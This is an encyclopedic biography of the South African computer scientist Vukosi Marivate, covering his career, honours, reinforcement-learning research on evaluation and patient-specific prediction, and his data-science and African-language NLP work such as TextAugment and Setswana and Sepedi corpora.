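# Vukosi Marivate: career and research in reinforcement learning, data science and African language technology

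## Education, posts and honours

Vukosi Marivate is a South African computer scientist at the University of Pretoria. He holds the ABSA UP Chair of Data Science, a professorship sponsored by the bank Absa, and directs the university's African Institute for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence (AfriDSAI). He is best known for language technology. He and his collaborators build datasets and software that let computers handle African languages such as isiZulu, Sepedi and Setswana. He co-founded the Deep Learning Indaba, a gathering for African machine-learning researchers; the Masakhane Research Foundation, which supports work on African languages; and the company Lelapa AI. In May 2026 South Africa's president awarded him the Order of Mapungubwe in Silver.

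His research falls into two branches of computing. Reinforcement learning, the subject of both his research degrees, is a type of machine learning in which a program tries actions and adjusts its choices according to the rewards or penalties that follow, without being told the right answer. Natural language processing (NLP), his main field since then, deals with human language as text or speech. Most NLP software learns from very large collections of examples, so it is harder to build for low-resource languages, which have little digital text, speech or annotated data. The term does not depend on the number of speakers, and isiZulu is a low-resource language even though millions of South Africans speak it at home.

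### Wits, 2007 to 2009

Marivate comes from Ga-Rankuwa, a township north of Pretoria, and studied electrical engineering at the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits) in Johannesburg. Wits dates his bachelor's degree to 2007 and his master's to 2009. Tshilidzi Marwala, now rector of the United Nations University, supervised the master's. Marwala's students at the time applied neural networks and similar methods to option pricing, epilepsy, faults in electrical equipment and wars between states. The University of Johannesburg's *Curriculum Vitae* (2018) for Marwala lists Marivate among 47 master's students, with Fulufhelo Nelwamondo as co-supervisor. It does not list him among the 28 doctoral students, so biographies that call him Marwala's doctoral student are wrong.

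His earliest papers are also practical. In *Autoencoder, Principal Component Analysis and Support Vector Regression for Data Imputation*, Marivate, Nelwamondo and Marwala (2007) looked for a way to fill gaps in HIV data that the Department of Health had collected at antenatal clinics in 2000. About 12,750 of roughly 16,500 records were usable. The researchers trained models on complete records of eleven variables, including age, education, province and HIV status. One model was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it in a narrower middle layer, which requires it to learn how the variables are related.

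To fill a gap, they ran a genetic algorithm, a search procedure that breeds new guesses from the best of the old ones. It proposed values for the missing entry $x_u$, set each beside the known entries $x_k$, and looked for the value that made this error smallest, where $f$ is the trained model:

$$\lVert (x_u, x_k) - f(x_u, x_k) \rVert^2$$

The reasoning is that a record with the right value in the gap resembles the training data, so the model should return it almost unchanged. The best accuracy, reached on some of the variables, was 97.4%. Running the data through principal component analysis first, a standard way of re-expressing correlated variables, improved the autoencoder's overall performance.

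A second project, described in *An Intelligent Multi-Agent Recommender System for Human Capacity Building* (Marivate, Ssali and Marwala, 2008), recommended training courses to engineers. It used two programs. One collected course descriptions from training companies' websites and extracted keywords from them, and the other searched the resulting database and ranked the courses for each user with a neural network. The training data came from a survey in which engineers at two firms, Hatch and ThyssenKrupp, chose and ranked their five best courses. The designers were asked to add a part that the employer could control, but they decided to represent only the engineers, who would be using the system.

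They reported 90% accuracy, but counted a prediction as correct if it came within one place of the engineer's own ranking. This test is lenient, because a program that always answered "third" would score 60% if the five ranks came up equally often. According to *Research @Wits*, the paper made Marivate a finalist in a student competition run by the engineering institute IEEE.

Marivate's master's dissertation addressed a weakness in how researchers used reinforcement learning to train programs to play board games. The usual method was self-play, in which a program plays itself repeatedly. This had worked very well for TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the 1990s, but a program trained only against itself can play badly against unfamiliar strategies. In *Investigation into the effect of Social Learning in Reinforcement Learning Board Game*, Marivate (2009) proposed training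 programs against one another, as members of a chess club learn from stronger players. The idea drew on the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of social learning, which concerns how people learn by observing others.

The learning method underneath was a standard one. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. The value of a position $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the total reward to expect from there on, with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below one:

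$$V_\pi(s) = E_\pi\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \mid s_0 = s\right]$$

At the start these values are arbitrary. After each move from $s$ to a new position $s'$, with reward $r$, the program computes

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

A positive $\delta$ means the old estimate was too low. The program then raises its estimate for $s$ and, by smaller amounts, for the positions that led there. It usually plays the move with the highest estimated value, but sometimes plays a random one to keep exploring, and does so less often as training goes on. In tic-tac-toe, the first of the two test games, a win earned 1, a loss −1 and everything else 0.

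*Social Learning Methods in Board Games* (Marivate and Marwala, 2008) describes the tic-tac-toe experiment, in which groups of players with slightly different learning settings trained for 50,000 games in one of two formats. In the round robin, every player played every other. In the modified Swiss tournament, each round matched a player that had just won with one that had just lost, roughly imitating a mentor and pupil. The first test had ten set positions, each with one correct move. Five required an immediate win, two a block or a forced draw, and three a move that would force a win later. The self-play program solved four positions, the best player from a Swiss group of four solved five, and the best from a Swiss group of six solved six. With groups of 16 and 32, the Swiss format sometimes produced as many as six players of this middling standard at once, and the round robin as many as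 two, but none became strong.

In the second test, direct competition, the evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Marivate and Marwala reported that the social players beat the self-play program by 50 games or more on average, but the sample of results they printed is much closer. The self-play program won 12,164 of the 20,000 games in which it moved first against four social players, and they won 12,205 of the 20,000 in which they moved first. This difference of 41 wins is well within the range of chance, and two of the four social players did worse than the self-play program.

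The dissertation's other game, Morabaraba, is a southern African board game with too many positions to list in a table, so the programs had to estimate values with an approximating function. The social players again did better on set positions, but Marivate reported that they were not superior in head-to-head play. The experiments suggest that training with other players taught the programs to solve more puzzles, at least on a test of ten, without clearly making them better at winning.

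### Rutgers, 2009 to 2015

Marivate went to Rutgers University in New Jersey in 2009 on a US government-funded Fulbright Science and Technology fellowship. His doctorate examined how to tell whether one learning algorithm is really better than another. He worked under Michael Littman, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, who had moved to Brown University by 2013 but remained his supervisor. The Rutgers record of his dissertation, *Improved empirical methods in reinforcement-learning evaluation* (2015), lists Littman as committee chair, Tina Eliassi-Rad and Amélie Marian as internal members and Susan Murphy as the outside member. Murphy is a statistician known for work on adapting medical treatment to individual patients, which suited a dissertation that used HIV treatment data. Marivate's degree is dated January 2015.

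### Posts

After the doctorate Marivate worked at the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), South Africa's national research organisation, and then moved to Pretoria.

| Period | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| After the doctorate, until about 2018 | Engineer | CSIR |
| About 2018 to the present | ABSA UP Chair of Data Science | University of Pretoria |
| In post in December 2024 | Associate professor of computer science | University of Pretoria |
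| By 2026 | Professor of computer science | University of Pretoria |
| In post in 2026 | Director of AfriDSAI | University of Pretoria |
| While associate professor | Co-founder and chief technology officer | Lelapa AI |

*UP's Prof Vukosi Marivate marks six years as ABSA Chair of Data* (University of Pretoria, December 2024) dates the start of his tenure to around 2018. Marwala's curriculum vitae, last updated in December 2018, still lists him at the CSIR, but it gives former students' last known jobs, which may be out of date. A move during 2018 would fit both sources.

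Marivate was an associate professor in December 2024, and Wits University described him in 2026 as a professor of computer science. This suggests that he was promoted to full professor in between, but it is not conclusive, because universities often use "professor" for both ranks. The University of Pretoria called him "Professor Vukosi Marivate" while he was still an associate professor.

The chair is separate from academic rank. A sponsored chair is a senior academic post funded by a company or foundation. It usually carries the sponsor's name, but the university employs the holder. University of Pretoria staff say Absa's sponsorship has paid for research and for programmes that train data scientists. Marivate has used the post to build a research group, Data Science for Social Impact (DSFSI). In the university's *UP's Prof Vukosi Marivate joins World Economic Forum's Young Global Leaders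 programme*, he describes the chair as a platform for problems he is "passionate about".

### Fellowships and awards

| Year | Honour | Awarding body | Purpose or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Science and Technology fellowship | Fulbright Program | Doctoral study at Rutgers |
| 2020 | 200 Young South Africans | *Mail & Guardian* newspaper | A list of notable young South Africans |
| 2020–21 | Harvard South Africa Fellowship | Harvard University | Study that included a leadership course at Harvard Business School |
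| 2023 | Young Global Leader | World Economic Forum | Three-year leadership programme |
| By 2024 | Exceptional Young Researcher Award | University of Pretoria, engineering and computing faculty | Research |
| 2025 | Emerging Pioneer Award | South African Institute of Computer Scientists and Information Technologists (SAICSIT) | Pioneering work in promoting computing as an academic discipline |
| 2026 | NSTF–South32 award for language-technology research software, with his team | National Science and Technology Forum (NSTF) | TextAugment, a software library for NLP |
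| 2026 | Order of Mapungubwe in Silver | President of South Africa | Contributions to data science, AI and NLP |

Marivate was also a fellow of the Future Professors Programme, a South African scheme that prepares early-career academics for professorships. He notes on his website that he was a fellow of a leadership institute for doctoral students at Rutgers.

Several of these honours are places on training programmes, which selectors award partly for promise. The World Economic Forum set up its Young Global Leaders programme in 2004. Members receive courses and mentoring and join a network of more than 1,500 current and former participants. Marivate told the University of Pretoria that he hoped to draw attention to African research in AI and language, and to find partners who could help get it to the people who need it. He argued that African countries have to spend a larger share of national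 income on research, and that this would take both public and private money.

Before its 2026 award, the NSTF twice named Marivate a finalist, once in its emerging-researcher category and once, in the 2022/2023 round, for a public repository of South African COVID-19 data that he led. He won neither time, though profiles of him sometimes confuse nominations with prizes.

Marivate's most significant honour is the Order of Mapungubwe, one of South Africa's National Orders, which The Presidency (2026) describes as the highest awards the country bestows through its president. The Government Gazette (2026) listed him in the order's second category, Silver, on 18 May 2026, and President Cyril Ramaphosa presented the honours in Pretoria the next day. NITheCS, a South African institute for theoretical and computational sciences of which Marivate is an associate, reported 38 recipients across all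 the orders in *Associates honoured with SA’s highest national awards* (2026). The citation credits him with having "significantly advanced both national and continental technological capabilities". The other Silver recipient in the South African Government's *National Orders 2026* (2026) was Keertan Dheda, a lung specialist who works on tuberculosis. Marwala, Marivate's supervisor at Wits, received the same order in Bronze in 2004.

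## Doctoral research on evaluating reinforcement learning

Researchers usually test reinforcement-learning (RL) algorithms in simulators, where a program can fail thousands of times without harming anyone. Outside simulators, data are scarce and mistakes can hurt people. In his dissertation, Marivate asked whether better evaluation methods could get RL algorithms "to work effectively with real-life data". He worked on three obstacles: designers tune algorithms so closely to one test that the algorithms may fail on others; some applications allow no trial runs; and a policy that works well on average may not suit a particular person.

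### Markov decision processes, Q-values and Bellman error

The mathematical model throughout is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, the probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that an action leads from one state to another, a reward for each step, and the discount factor $\gamma$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In a medical case, the state might be the amount of virus in a patient's blood, the action a combination of drugs, and the reward a number that rises as this amount falls.

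The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward to expect from taking it now and following a policy $\pi$ from then on. True Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which $a'$ is the action that the policy picks in the next state:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = E\left[r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',a')\right]$$

An estimate of the Q-values usually does not satisfy the Bellman equation, and the gap between the equation's two sides is the Bellman error. The correction $\delta$ in Marivate's board-game programs was a one-step sample of this error. Anyone with recorded states, actions and rewards can compute these samples without knowing the true Q-values, so Bellman error is an obvious candidate for judging an algorithm from data.

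### Testing on many environments

A standard reinforcement learning test problem is mountain-car, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, by Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, points out that a designer could submit a program with the best policy already built in, and it would beat every program that learns. Overfitting to an environment is usually less deliberate. Designers try one setting after another in the simulator until something works, which builds their knowledge of that environment into the algorithm.

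They proposed defining a distribution of environments, letting designers tune on some of them, and testing on new ones. In the open version, designers know the distribution. In the secret version, designers see only a fixed sample from it, which gives better protection but requires a trusted third party to run the test.

Marivate adopted this approach from Whiteson's group. His dissertation added a formal measure of the "capacity" of a family of algorithms and a bound on how far their performance on the whole distribution can differ from their performance on a sample. Capacity matters in learning theory because a designer with many settings to choose from is more likely to find one that suits the sample by luck.

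Marivate and Littman (2013), in *An Ensemble of Linearly Combined Reinforcement-Learning Agents*, tried to do well on such tests by combining several learners instead of perfecting one. Each learner $k$ produces its own estimates $Q_k$, and another program, the meta-learner, gives each learner a weight $w_k$:

$$Q_W(s,a) = \sum_k w_k\, Q_k(s,a)$$

The researchers first train the base learners, then freeze them and use the meta-learner to find the weights that minimize the combination's squared Bellman error. Training everything at once gave less stable results.

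An example with invented numbers shows how the weights can change which way the car goes. Suppose the car loses one point every time step, so all values are negative. Learner A values going left at −40 and right at −30, and learner B values left at −20 and right at −36. With weights of 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B, the combined values are −25 for left and −34.5 for right, so the car goes left. Swapping the weights gives −35 for left and −31.5 for right, so the car goes right.

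The meta-learner compares weightings by checking their estimates against what happens next. Suppose the car goes left, loses a point, and reaches a state where A values the next action at −30 and B values it at −19. Without discounting, the weighting that favours B changes its estimate for the move from −25 to −22.75, a gap of 2.25. The weighting that favours A changes its estimate from −35 to −28.25, a gap of 6.75. This step counts in B's favour because the gap is smaller. The meta-learner adds up the squared gaps over many steps.

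For the experiment, Marivate and Littman used ten training versions of mountain-car from a family that varied the noise in the car's observations and the outcomes of its actions. They ran ten learners with different settings on each version and kept the best. Some of the winners had equivalent settings, so they chose four by hand as base learners. They gave each program 1,000 training episodes on each of five test versions. The meta-learner had to share its episodes equally with its base learners. Scores came from the last 50 episodes, averaged over five runs. The meta-learner consistently scored higher than the best single base learner.

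Marivate and Littman called their results initial, and a two-page result of this size can show only that the idea is worth pursuing. Five versions of one small problem are weak evidence about other problems, and with five runs each, luck could explain small differences. They reported no significance test. They also left out two natural comparisons. The first is a single learner chosen for its average score across all ten training versions, since each of the four was chosen as the best on an individual version. The second is a plain average of the four, without which it is unclear whether the learned weights made the difference.

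### Judging an algorithm from recorded data

In offline evaluation, researchers judge a policy or algorithm from data already collected, without trying it out. Marivate gave three examples of where this is necessary: driving a robot car, which is expensive to test; treating a disease, which raises ethical questions; and playing a human chess master, which is impractical to repeat at will.

Bellman error seems made for the purpose, but it can mislead. One reason is chance. Each record shows only one of the outcomes that could have followed an action, whereas the Bellman equation concerns their average. If $y$ is the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next state, then

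$$E\left[(Q(s,a) - y)^2\right] = \left(Q(s,a) - E[y]\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y)$$

The first term on the right is the squared Bellman error, and the second is noise that depends on the estimate under test. This noise biases the error computed from recorded data unless the environment is deterministic, as Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*.

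The noise can give a wrong estimate a lower error than the correct one. Suppose, with invented numbers and no discounting, that an action leads with equal probability to state X, which gives a reward of 0, or state Y, which gives a reward of 10. The correct values are 5 for the action, 0 for X and 10 for Y. Each record contains only one of the two outcomes, so the correct estimate is off by 5 at the action, for a squared error of 25. A wrong estimate that keeps the action at 5 but values X at 2.5 and Y at 7.5 is off by 2.5 at the action and by 2.5 at the reward. Its squared errors total 12.5, half that of the correct estimate.

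Even without noise, an inaccurate estimate can have a small Bellman error, because errors on the two sides of the Bellman equation can cancel. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) studies this weak link between Bellman error and accuracy. With a discount factor of 0.99, an estimate that is 100 too high everywhere makes one side of the equation 100 too high and the other 99 too high, so the Bellman error is only 1. An estimate that alternates between 10 too high and 10 too low from one step to the next is ten times as accurate, but its Bellman error is 19.9.

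Marivate proposed a new metric, the "relative Bellman update error". In his dissertation abstract, he reports that he compared it with several other offline metrics and that it addresses shortcomings in standard approaches. The abstract contains no formula or figures, so it doesn't show how much better the metric was, or on which problems. *Research @Rutgers*, Marivate's page about these years, also lists a poster with Littman, *An Offline Evaluation Metric for Comparing Value Functions*. Ranking value estimates against one another is a more modest goal than predicting how well a policy will do in the world.

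Marivate made much the same distinction in November 2015, after Yunshi (2015) asked an RL mailing list how to judge a policy learned from historical data (*How to evaluate a policy learnt from batch Q learning?*). Marivate replied that he had mostly compared the Q-values of different policies with each other or against the optimal policy. He wrote that judging real-world performance requires plenty of data from all the possible states, and that rarely visited states remain a problem. He suggested building a model from the data and simulating the policy in it, accounting for the model's uncertainty if data were short. Csaba Szepesvári, a leading RL theorist, was more sceptical. He doubted that there was any sound way to evaluate a policy without strong assumptions, other than running it on the real system or a trusted simulator.

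### Predictions for individual patients

In 2014, Marivate published his own attempt at a model with uncertainty, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Batch Personalized Sequential Decision Making*, with Littman and two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, Jessica Chemali and Emma Brunskill. They wanted to predict how well a course of treatment would work for a particular patient. They identified three reasons such a prediction is uncertain: the patient may differ from most people in the data, the data may be sparse, and chance affects the outcome even when the probabilities are known exactly.

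The method first looks for hidden groups of patients who respond differently to treatment, using expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure for data with missing labels. Starting from a guess about the groups, the program computes the probability that each patient belongs to each group, given the patient's characteristics and the course of the illness. It then re-estimates each group from all the patients, weighted by those probabilities, and repeats both steps. The researchers chose the number of groups by trying several and checking the predictions on patients whose data they had held back.

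A new patient has no treatment history yet, so the program works from characteristics $f$, such as age. If group $c$ makes up a share $\rho_c$ of patients, and $N(f \mid \mu_c, \Sigma_c)$ is the bell-shaped distribution of characteristics within it, the probability that the patient belongs to the group is

$$w_c = \frac{\rho_c\, N(f \mid \mu_c, \Sigma_c)}{\sum_{c'} \rho_{c'}\, N(f \mid \mu_{c'}, \Sigma_{c'})}$$

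The method also accounts for sparse data. If two out of four patients improved on a drug, the best guess at the improvement rate is 50%, just as it is if 200 out of 400 improved, but the smaller sample is compatible with a much wider range of true rates. The method therefore keeps a whole distribution, known as a Dirichlet distribution, over the possible transition probabilities for each group, state and treatment. The distribution is wider where there are fewer records.

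To make a prediction, the program picks a group at random, weighted by the patient's probability of belonging to each one. It then draws one set of transition probabilities for that group and simulates the treatment step by step. It repeats this many times and reports a range instead of an average. An 80% range leaves out the lowest and highest tenths of the simulated results.

The researchers scored these ranges with a loss that penalises both width and misses. For an 80% range, the loss is a tenth of the width plus the distance by which the patient's actual result fell outside the range. A very wide range rarely misses but still has a high loss, so the loss is lowest for a narrow range that contains the result.

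They tried the method on EuResist, a collection of HIV treatment records from several European countries with 18,467 patients. They considered patients who had at most two therapies over 24 months between 2000 and 2010, and kept the ten most common drug combinations. The state consisted of the viral load, sorted into bands, and the stage of treatment. They used interpolation to fill in the months without a measurement. The reward was higher when a patient carried less virus over the whole period.

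The training set had 6,552 samples and the validation set had 200, including 50 from patients who had followed one of the most common two-stage treatments. Predictions improved as the number of groups increased up to three, and the researchers concluded that the data held at least three subpopulations. The model put 62% of patients in the largest group, 24% in another and 14% in the smallest. Extra groups can also improve a model by making up for what it leaves out, so the result does not mean that there are three biological kinds of HIV patient.

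The most interesting result came from comparing two treatment policies for 200 patients. For patients who very probably belonged to the largest group, one policy had higher predicted returns and narrower ranges. For those who almost certainly did not, the other policy did quite well. The first policy had extremely wide ranges for these patients, partly because the smaller groups supplied less data. In a model without groups, one policy would have appeared better for everybody.

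Marivate and colleagues warned that this was an illustration of the method on real records, not a rigorous evaluation of HIV treatments. Doctors had chosen the drugs, whereas a trial would have assigned them at random. If doctors gave one combination mainly to sicker patients, and the records did not capture the difference, the model would wrongly attribute those patients' worse outcomes to the drugs. In the dissertation Marivate also applied the method to data on fund-raising appeals by non-profit organisations.

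### Inferring intentions from behaviour

In a paper written early in his doctorate, Marivate had already used expectation-maximisation to find hidden groups, but for a different problem, inverse reinforcement learning. There, a program tries to infer from examples of someone's behaviour what rewards they are pursuing. Most methods assumed that all the examples served the same goal. But a driver may want to arrive safely one day and quickly the next, and the trips aren't labelled by goal. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) dropped this assumption in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*.

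The program groups the examples and infers a reward function for each group. It assumes that people usually, but not always, take the better action, so an action's probability rises with its Q-value:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

It then adjusts the rewards until the observed actions are as likely as possible. The researchers called this step maximum likelihood inverse reinforcement learning.

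In a grid test, one expert avoided puddles while crossing a five-by-five grid and another ignored them. From 12 unlabelled paths, the program recovered both preferences. It allowed for five groups, and the other three were copies of these two. In a driving simulator, a person demonstrated four styles of driving, from safe to deliberately destructive. For imitating a new example of one style, grouping the examples worked better than learning from the new example alone or from all the examples mixed together. Both tests were small, and the simulator test covered imitation of only one of the four styles.

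Monica Babeş-Vroman was the first author and Marivate the second. Littman and Kaushik Subramanian of Georgia Tech were the other authors. Brown University's list of Littman's doctoral students gives the title of Babeş-Vroman's thesis as *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which suggests that the core method belonged more to her research than to Marivate's.

### Later use of the work

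An early citation of the dissertation appears in Jiang and Li's *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which cites it and two other works for the point that the bias of model-based estimates is generally hard to measure from data. Lihong Li had been Littman's doctoral student at Rutgers a few years before Marivate.

The point also applies to the HIV predictions. Their ranges allow for sparse data, but not for a model that leaves out something important. With such a model, more data would narrow the ranges without correcting them.

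The main alternative, importance sampling, needs no model of the environment. It gives more weight to recorded histories that the new policy would have been likely to produce, by multiplying one ratio of probabilities for every step. This removes the bias, but the weights can explode. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose the recorded action in each of 24 months, that history gets a weight of almost 17 million. Jiang and Li combined the two approaches. Their estimator starts from a model's prediction $\hat{V}$ and uses the ratio $\rho_t$ to correct it with what actually happened:

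$$V_t = \hat{V}(s_t) + \rho_t\left(r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - \hat{Q}(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

A good model keeps the correction small, and a poor one does not bias the result.

*Transfer Learning Across Patient Variations with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2016) and *Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden-Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2017) both cite the 2014 paper. Their models describe differences between patients with hidden numerical parameters instead of assigning each patient to one of a few groups.

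Researchers also kept working on Bellman error, though this alone doesn't show that they drew on Marivate's metric. By the early 2020s many had given up on using it to choose policies. Zitovsky and colleagues revived the idea by fitting a regression that predicts the average outcome of each action, then measuring the gap from that average instead of from single records. In the example with states X and Y, the correct estimate would then have an error of zero and the wrong one would not. The method did well on tasks that included Atari games, and they proved that a small Bellman error does guarantee good values if the data cover the possible states and actions well enough. Marivate had also stressed coverage on the mailing list. The problem is still not settled. In *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call tuning from data a long-standing problem, because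 the usual evaluation methods either vary too much or have settings that also need tuning.

The 2011 paper has had the clearest influence on later work. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite it for the problem now called multi-intention inverse reinforcement learning. They note that the early methods typically require users to know the number of groups in advance, and that the results depend heavily on hand-designed features. Their method instead groups examples by similarity of behaviour first, then infers a reward for each group. They report better results than Ess-InfoGAIL, a recent neural-network method, without fixing the number of groups.

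In 2020, other researchers used the 2011 approach to sort students into types by their behaviour, according to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026). That study described students with 17 discrete features, and the 2026 paper identifies this as the main limit of such methods, which do not extend to large, continuous sets of states. The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) still uses expectation-maximisation, but weighs the possible intentions anew at every step, whereas Babeş-Vroman and her co-authors assumed one intention per example. The newer model can therefore represent a driver who sets out calmly and starts to hurry halfway.

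## Data science and language research at the CSIR and the University of Pretoria

### Crime reports on social media

At the CSIR, Marivate turned from reinforcement learning to social media, where he looked for reports of crime and accidents. Many crimes in South Africa go unreported, and the official statistics came out too rarely and in too little detail for his purposes. For *Extracting South African safety and security incident patterns from social media* (Marivate, 2015), he collected more than 60,000 Twitter posts over three months by monitoring keywords about crime and safety, and studied which topics recurred. He hoped to use the results in software that would detect incidents automatically.

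In 2015 and 2016 he and his colleague Nyalleng Moorosi led a student project on the same problem. LeeAnne Masilela, one of the four students, describes it in *Project Siphon*, on the website of DSIDE, a data science internship programme. The students gathered posts from Twitter and Facebook, replaced slang and abbreviations with standard words, looked up the coordinates of addresses, and plotted the incidents on maps and daily charts. They left verification for later, so the maps showed the incidents people had posted about, whether or not they had happened. Pelonomi Moiloa, later a co-founder of Lelapa AI, wrote the 2016 paper *Catching Crime* with Marivate, and Moorosi wrote a paper on privacy with him.

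By June 2018 Marivate was acting head of the CSIR's data science group. In *Social media data used to identify crime patterns* (Letsebe, 2018), he said his team had helped build the analytics for a safety app in Tshwane, the municipality that includes Pretoria. He also warned that relying on past data can perpetuate discrimination, and that people on social media may represent only part of the population. Masilela said about 22% of South Africans had active accounts.

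Marivate does not seem to have presented his move to text as an extension of his doctorate. His October 2018 interview with Charrington (2018), *Advanced Reinforcement Learning & Data Science for Social Impact with Vukosi Marivate*, had "two distinct parts", one on each subject. A simpler explanation for the move is the crime project, whose data consisted of short, informal messages that software had to interpret. By 2019, most of his group's data was text, according to the University of Pretoria (2019).

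### The chair and DSFSI

Absa's sponsorship of the chair pays for people as well as projects. In November 2023, for example, DSFSI welcomed Idris Abdulmumin as a postdoctoral fellow through the chair. The University of Pretoria's 2024 statement on the partnership does not state the amount of the sponsorship or any conditions.

DSFSI, the research group Marivate leads, works on data science for society, which continues the kind of work he did at the CSIR, and on language technology for local languages. In its 2025 call for students, the group offered fellowships, assistantships and project funding. By August 2026 it had 62 public code repositories and a catalogue of more than 50 datasets.

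### TextAugment

Programs that sort text into categories learn from examples that people have labelled, and labelling costs money. In *Improving short text classification through global augmentation methods* (2019), Marivate and Tshephisho Sefara, who worked at the CSIR, tested ways to enlarge a small labelled set by adding altered copies of its sentences. They released their methods as TextAugment, the software library that won the 2026 NSTF award.

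Its main method uses word2vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The program picks a word at random, finds its neighbours, and replaces it with one of them, favouring the closest. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors $u$ and $v$ point the same way:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

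In an example from the documentation for DSFSI's *TextAugment* library, "The stories are good" becomes "The films are good". If a person has labelled the first sentence as positive, the second can take the same label without further work. Five such copies turn one labelled sentence into six. The method works only if the new word leaves the label correct. Swapping "stories" for "films" keeps the label correct when the task is to detect opinions, but could make it wrong when the task is to separate book reviews from film reviews.

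Another method takes synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words that linguists compiled. It can go wrong when a word has several senses. The documentation includes the output "John is give out to town", because "go" can mean "break down", and WordNet lists "give out" as a synonym for that sense. A third method translates a sentence into another language and back. The last, mixup, blends two examples instead of changing words. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the numerical forms of two texts and $y_1$ and $y_2$ their labels, the new example is

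$$\hat{X} = \lambda X_1 + (1-\lambda) X_2, \qquad \hat{y} = \lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda) y_2$$

With $\lambda = 0.9$, a positive and a negative post produce an example that counts as 90% positive. This makes the program less likely to memorise individual examples.

Marivate and Sefara tested the methods on news articles, tweets labelled by sentiment, and posts labelled for hate speech. They made five altered copies of each training text. For a fair comparison, they trained the program without augmentation on each original text six times. Augmentation lowered the error on the news articles and the tweets, and adding mixup generally lowered it further. Translation worked well on news but less well on hate speech, and it cost too much to use on the larger sets.

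They showed the gain over unaugmented data only in charts, so its exact size is unclear. The figures they printed compare five copies with ten. With 1,000 news items, doubling the copies cut the error from 18.24% to 18.09%. Increasing the real data to 10,000 items, still with five copies, cut it from 18.24% to 12.14%, a reduction about 40 times as large. On the tweets, going from five copies to ten raised the error slightly, from 25.43% to 25.76%.

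All three datasets were in English, and the word vectors came from large collections of English text. The experiments simulated a shortage of data by limiting the number of labelled texts, but a low-resource language also lacks the text needed to learn good vectors.

### Setswana and Sepedi news

Marivate and Sefara tried the method on South African languages the following year. They worked with Vongani Chabalala, Keamogetswe Makhaya, Tumisho Mokgonyane, Rethabile Mokoena and Abiodun Modupe on *Investigating an approach for low resource language dataset creation, curation and classification* (2020). The team took headlines from the Facebook pages of two public radio stations, 219 in Setswana and 491 in Sepedi, and sorted them into ten categories such as crime, sport and traffic. They learned word vectors from larger unlabelled collections, including the Bible, the constitution and Wikipedia.

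They also added a check on the altered sentences. The program computes a vector for the whole sentence before and after a replacement, and keeps the new version only if the two vectors are similar enough. This should catch replacements that are close to the original word but don't fit the sentence.

Augmentation improved most of the classifiers, according to charts. The researchers did not finish testing the check on Setswana. The Setswana classifiers mostly recognised only "general news" and "other", because those categories dominated the data. With 219 headlines in ten categories, some categories had very few examples to copy, and replacing words could not make up for the lack of variety.

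### Government texts in eleven languages

The group's next datasets were much larger. South Africa's government translates some of its publications into all 11 official written languages, so the same text exists in each. *Preparing the Vuk'uzenzele and ZA-gov-multilingual South African multilingual corpora* (Lastrucci, Dzingirai et al., 2023) describes a collection of 53 editions of the government magazine *Vuk'uzenzele* and 162 cabinet statements. Richard Lastrucci and Isheanesu Dzingirai had worked on collecting text as DSFSI interns in 2022/23. Marivate was the last author, after Jenalea Rajab, Andani Madodonga, Matimba Shingange and Daniel Njini.

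Translation software needs texts matched sentence by sentence. To find matches, the team used LASER, a Facebook program that turns a sentence in any of many languages into a vector of 1,024 numbers. Translations of the same sentence should have similar vectors. The team compared the vectors by cosine similarity and counted pairs that scored at least 0.65. The cabinet statements produced up to 18,984 such pairs between two languages, and the magazine up to 2,202.

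They tested the data by further training a multilingual translation model on the matched sentences and having it translate into English. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. After training on the cabinet statements, the model scored 35.4 for Xitsonga, a language absent from its earlier training, but only 9.7 for Tshivenda and 8.0 for isiNdebele.

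Tshivenda and isiNdebele also had more matched pairs with each other than any other two languages. The many matches and poor translations may mean that LASER paired sentences that do not correspond. With the same number of sentences, an older collection, Autshumato, gave better scores for both languages (17.2 and 12.2). However, each model was tested on sentences from its own collection, so the older test may have been easier. The researchers said linguists still needed to examine the translations.

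Other researchers have since used the magazine to build a speech dataset. *The Esethu Framework* (2025) describes the dataset, which consists of recordings of people reading the magazine's articles aloud in isiXhosa, and gives the magazine's readable style as a reason for choosing it.

### PuoBERTa

The group used the Setswana portions of both collections in its own language model. In *PuoBERTa*, Marivate, Mots'Oehli and colleagues (2023) trained the model by hiding words in Setswana text and having it predict them. A model trained this way can then learn a specific task from fewer labelled examples. Moseli Mots'Oehli of the University of Hawaii had built an earlier Setswana model. The other authors were Valencia Wagner of Sol Plaatje University, Lastrucci and Dzingirai.

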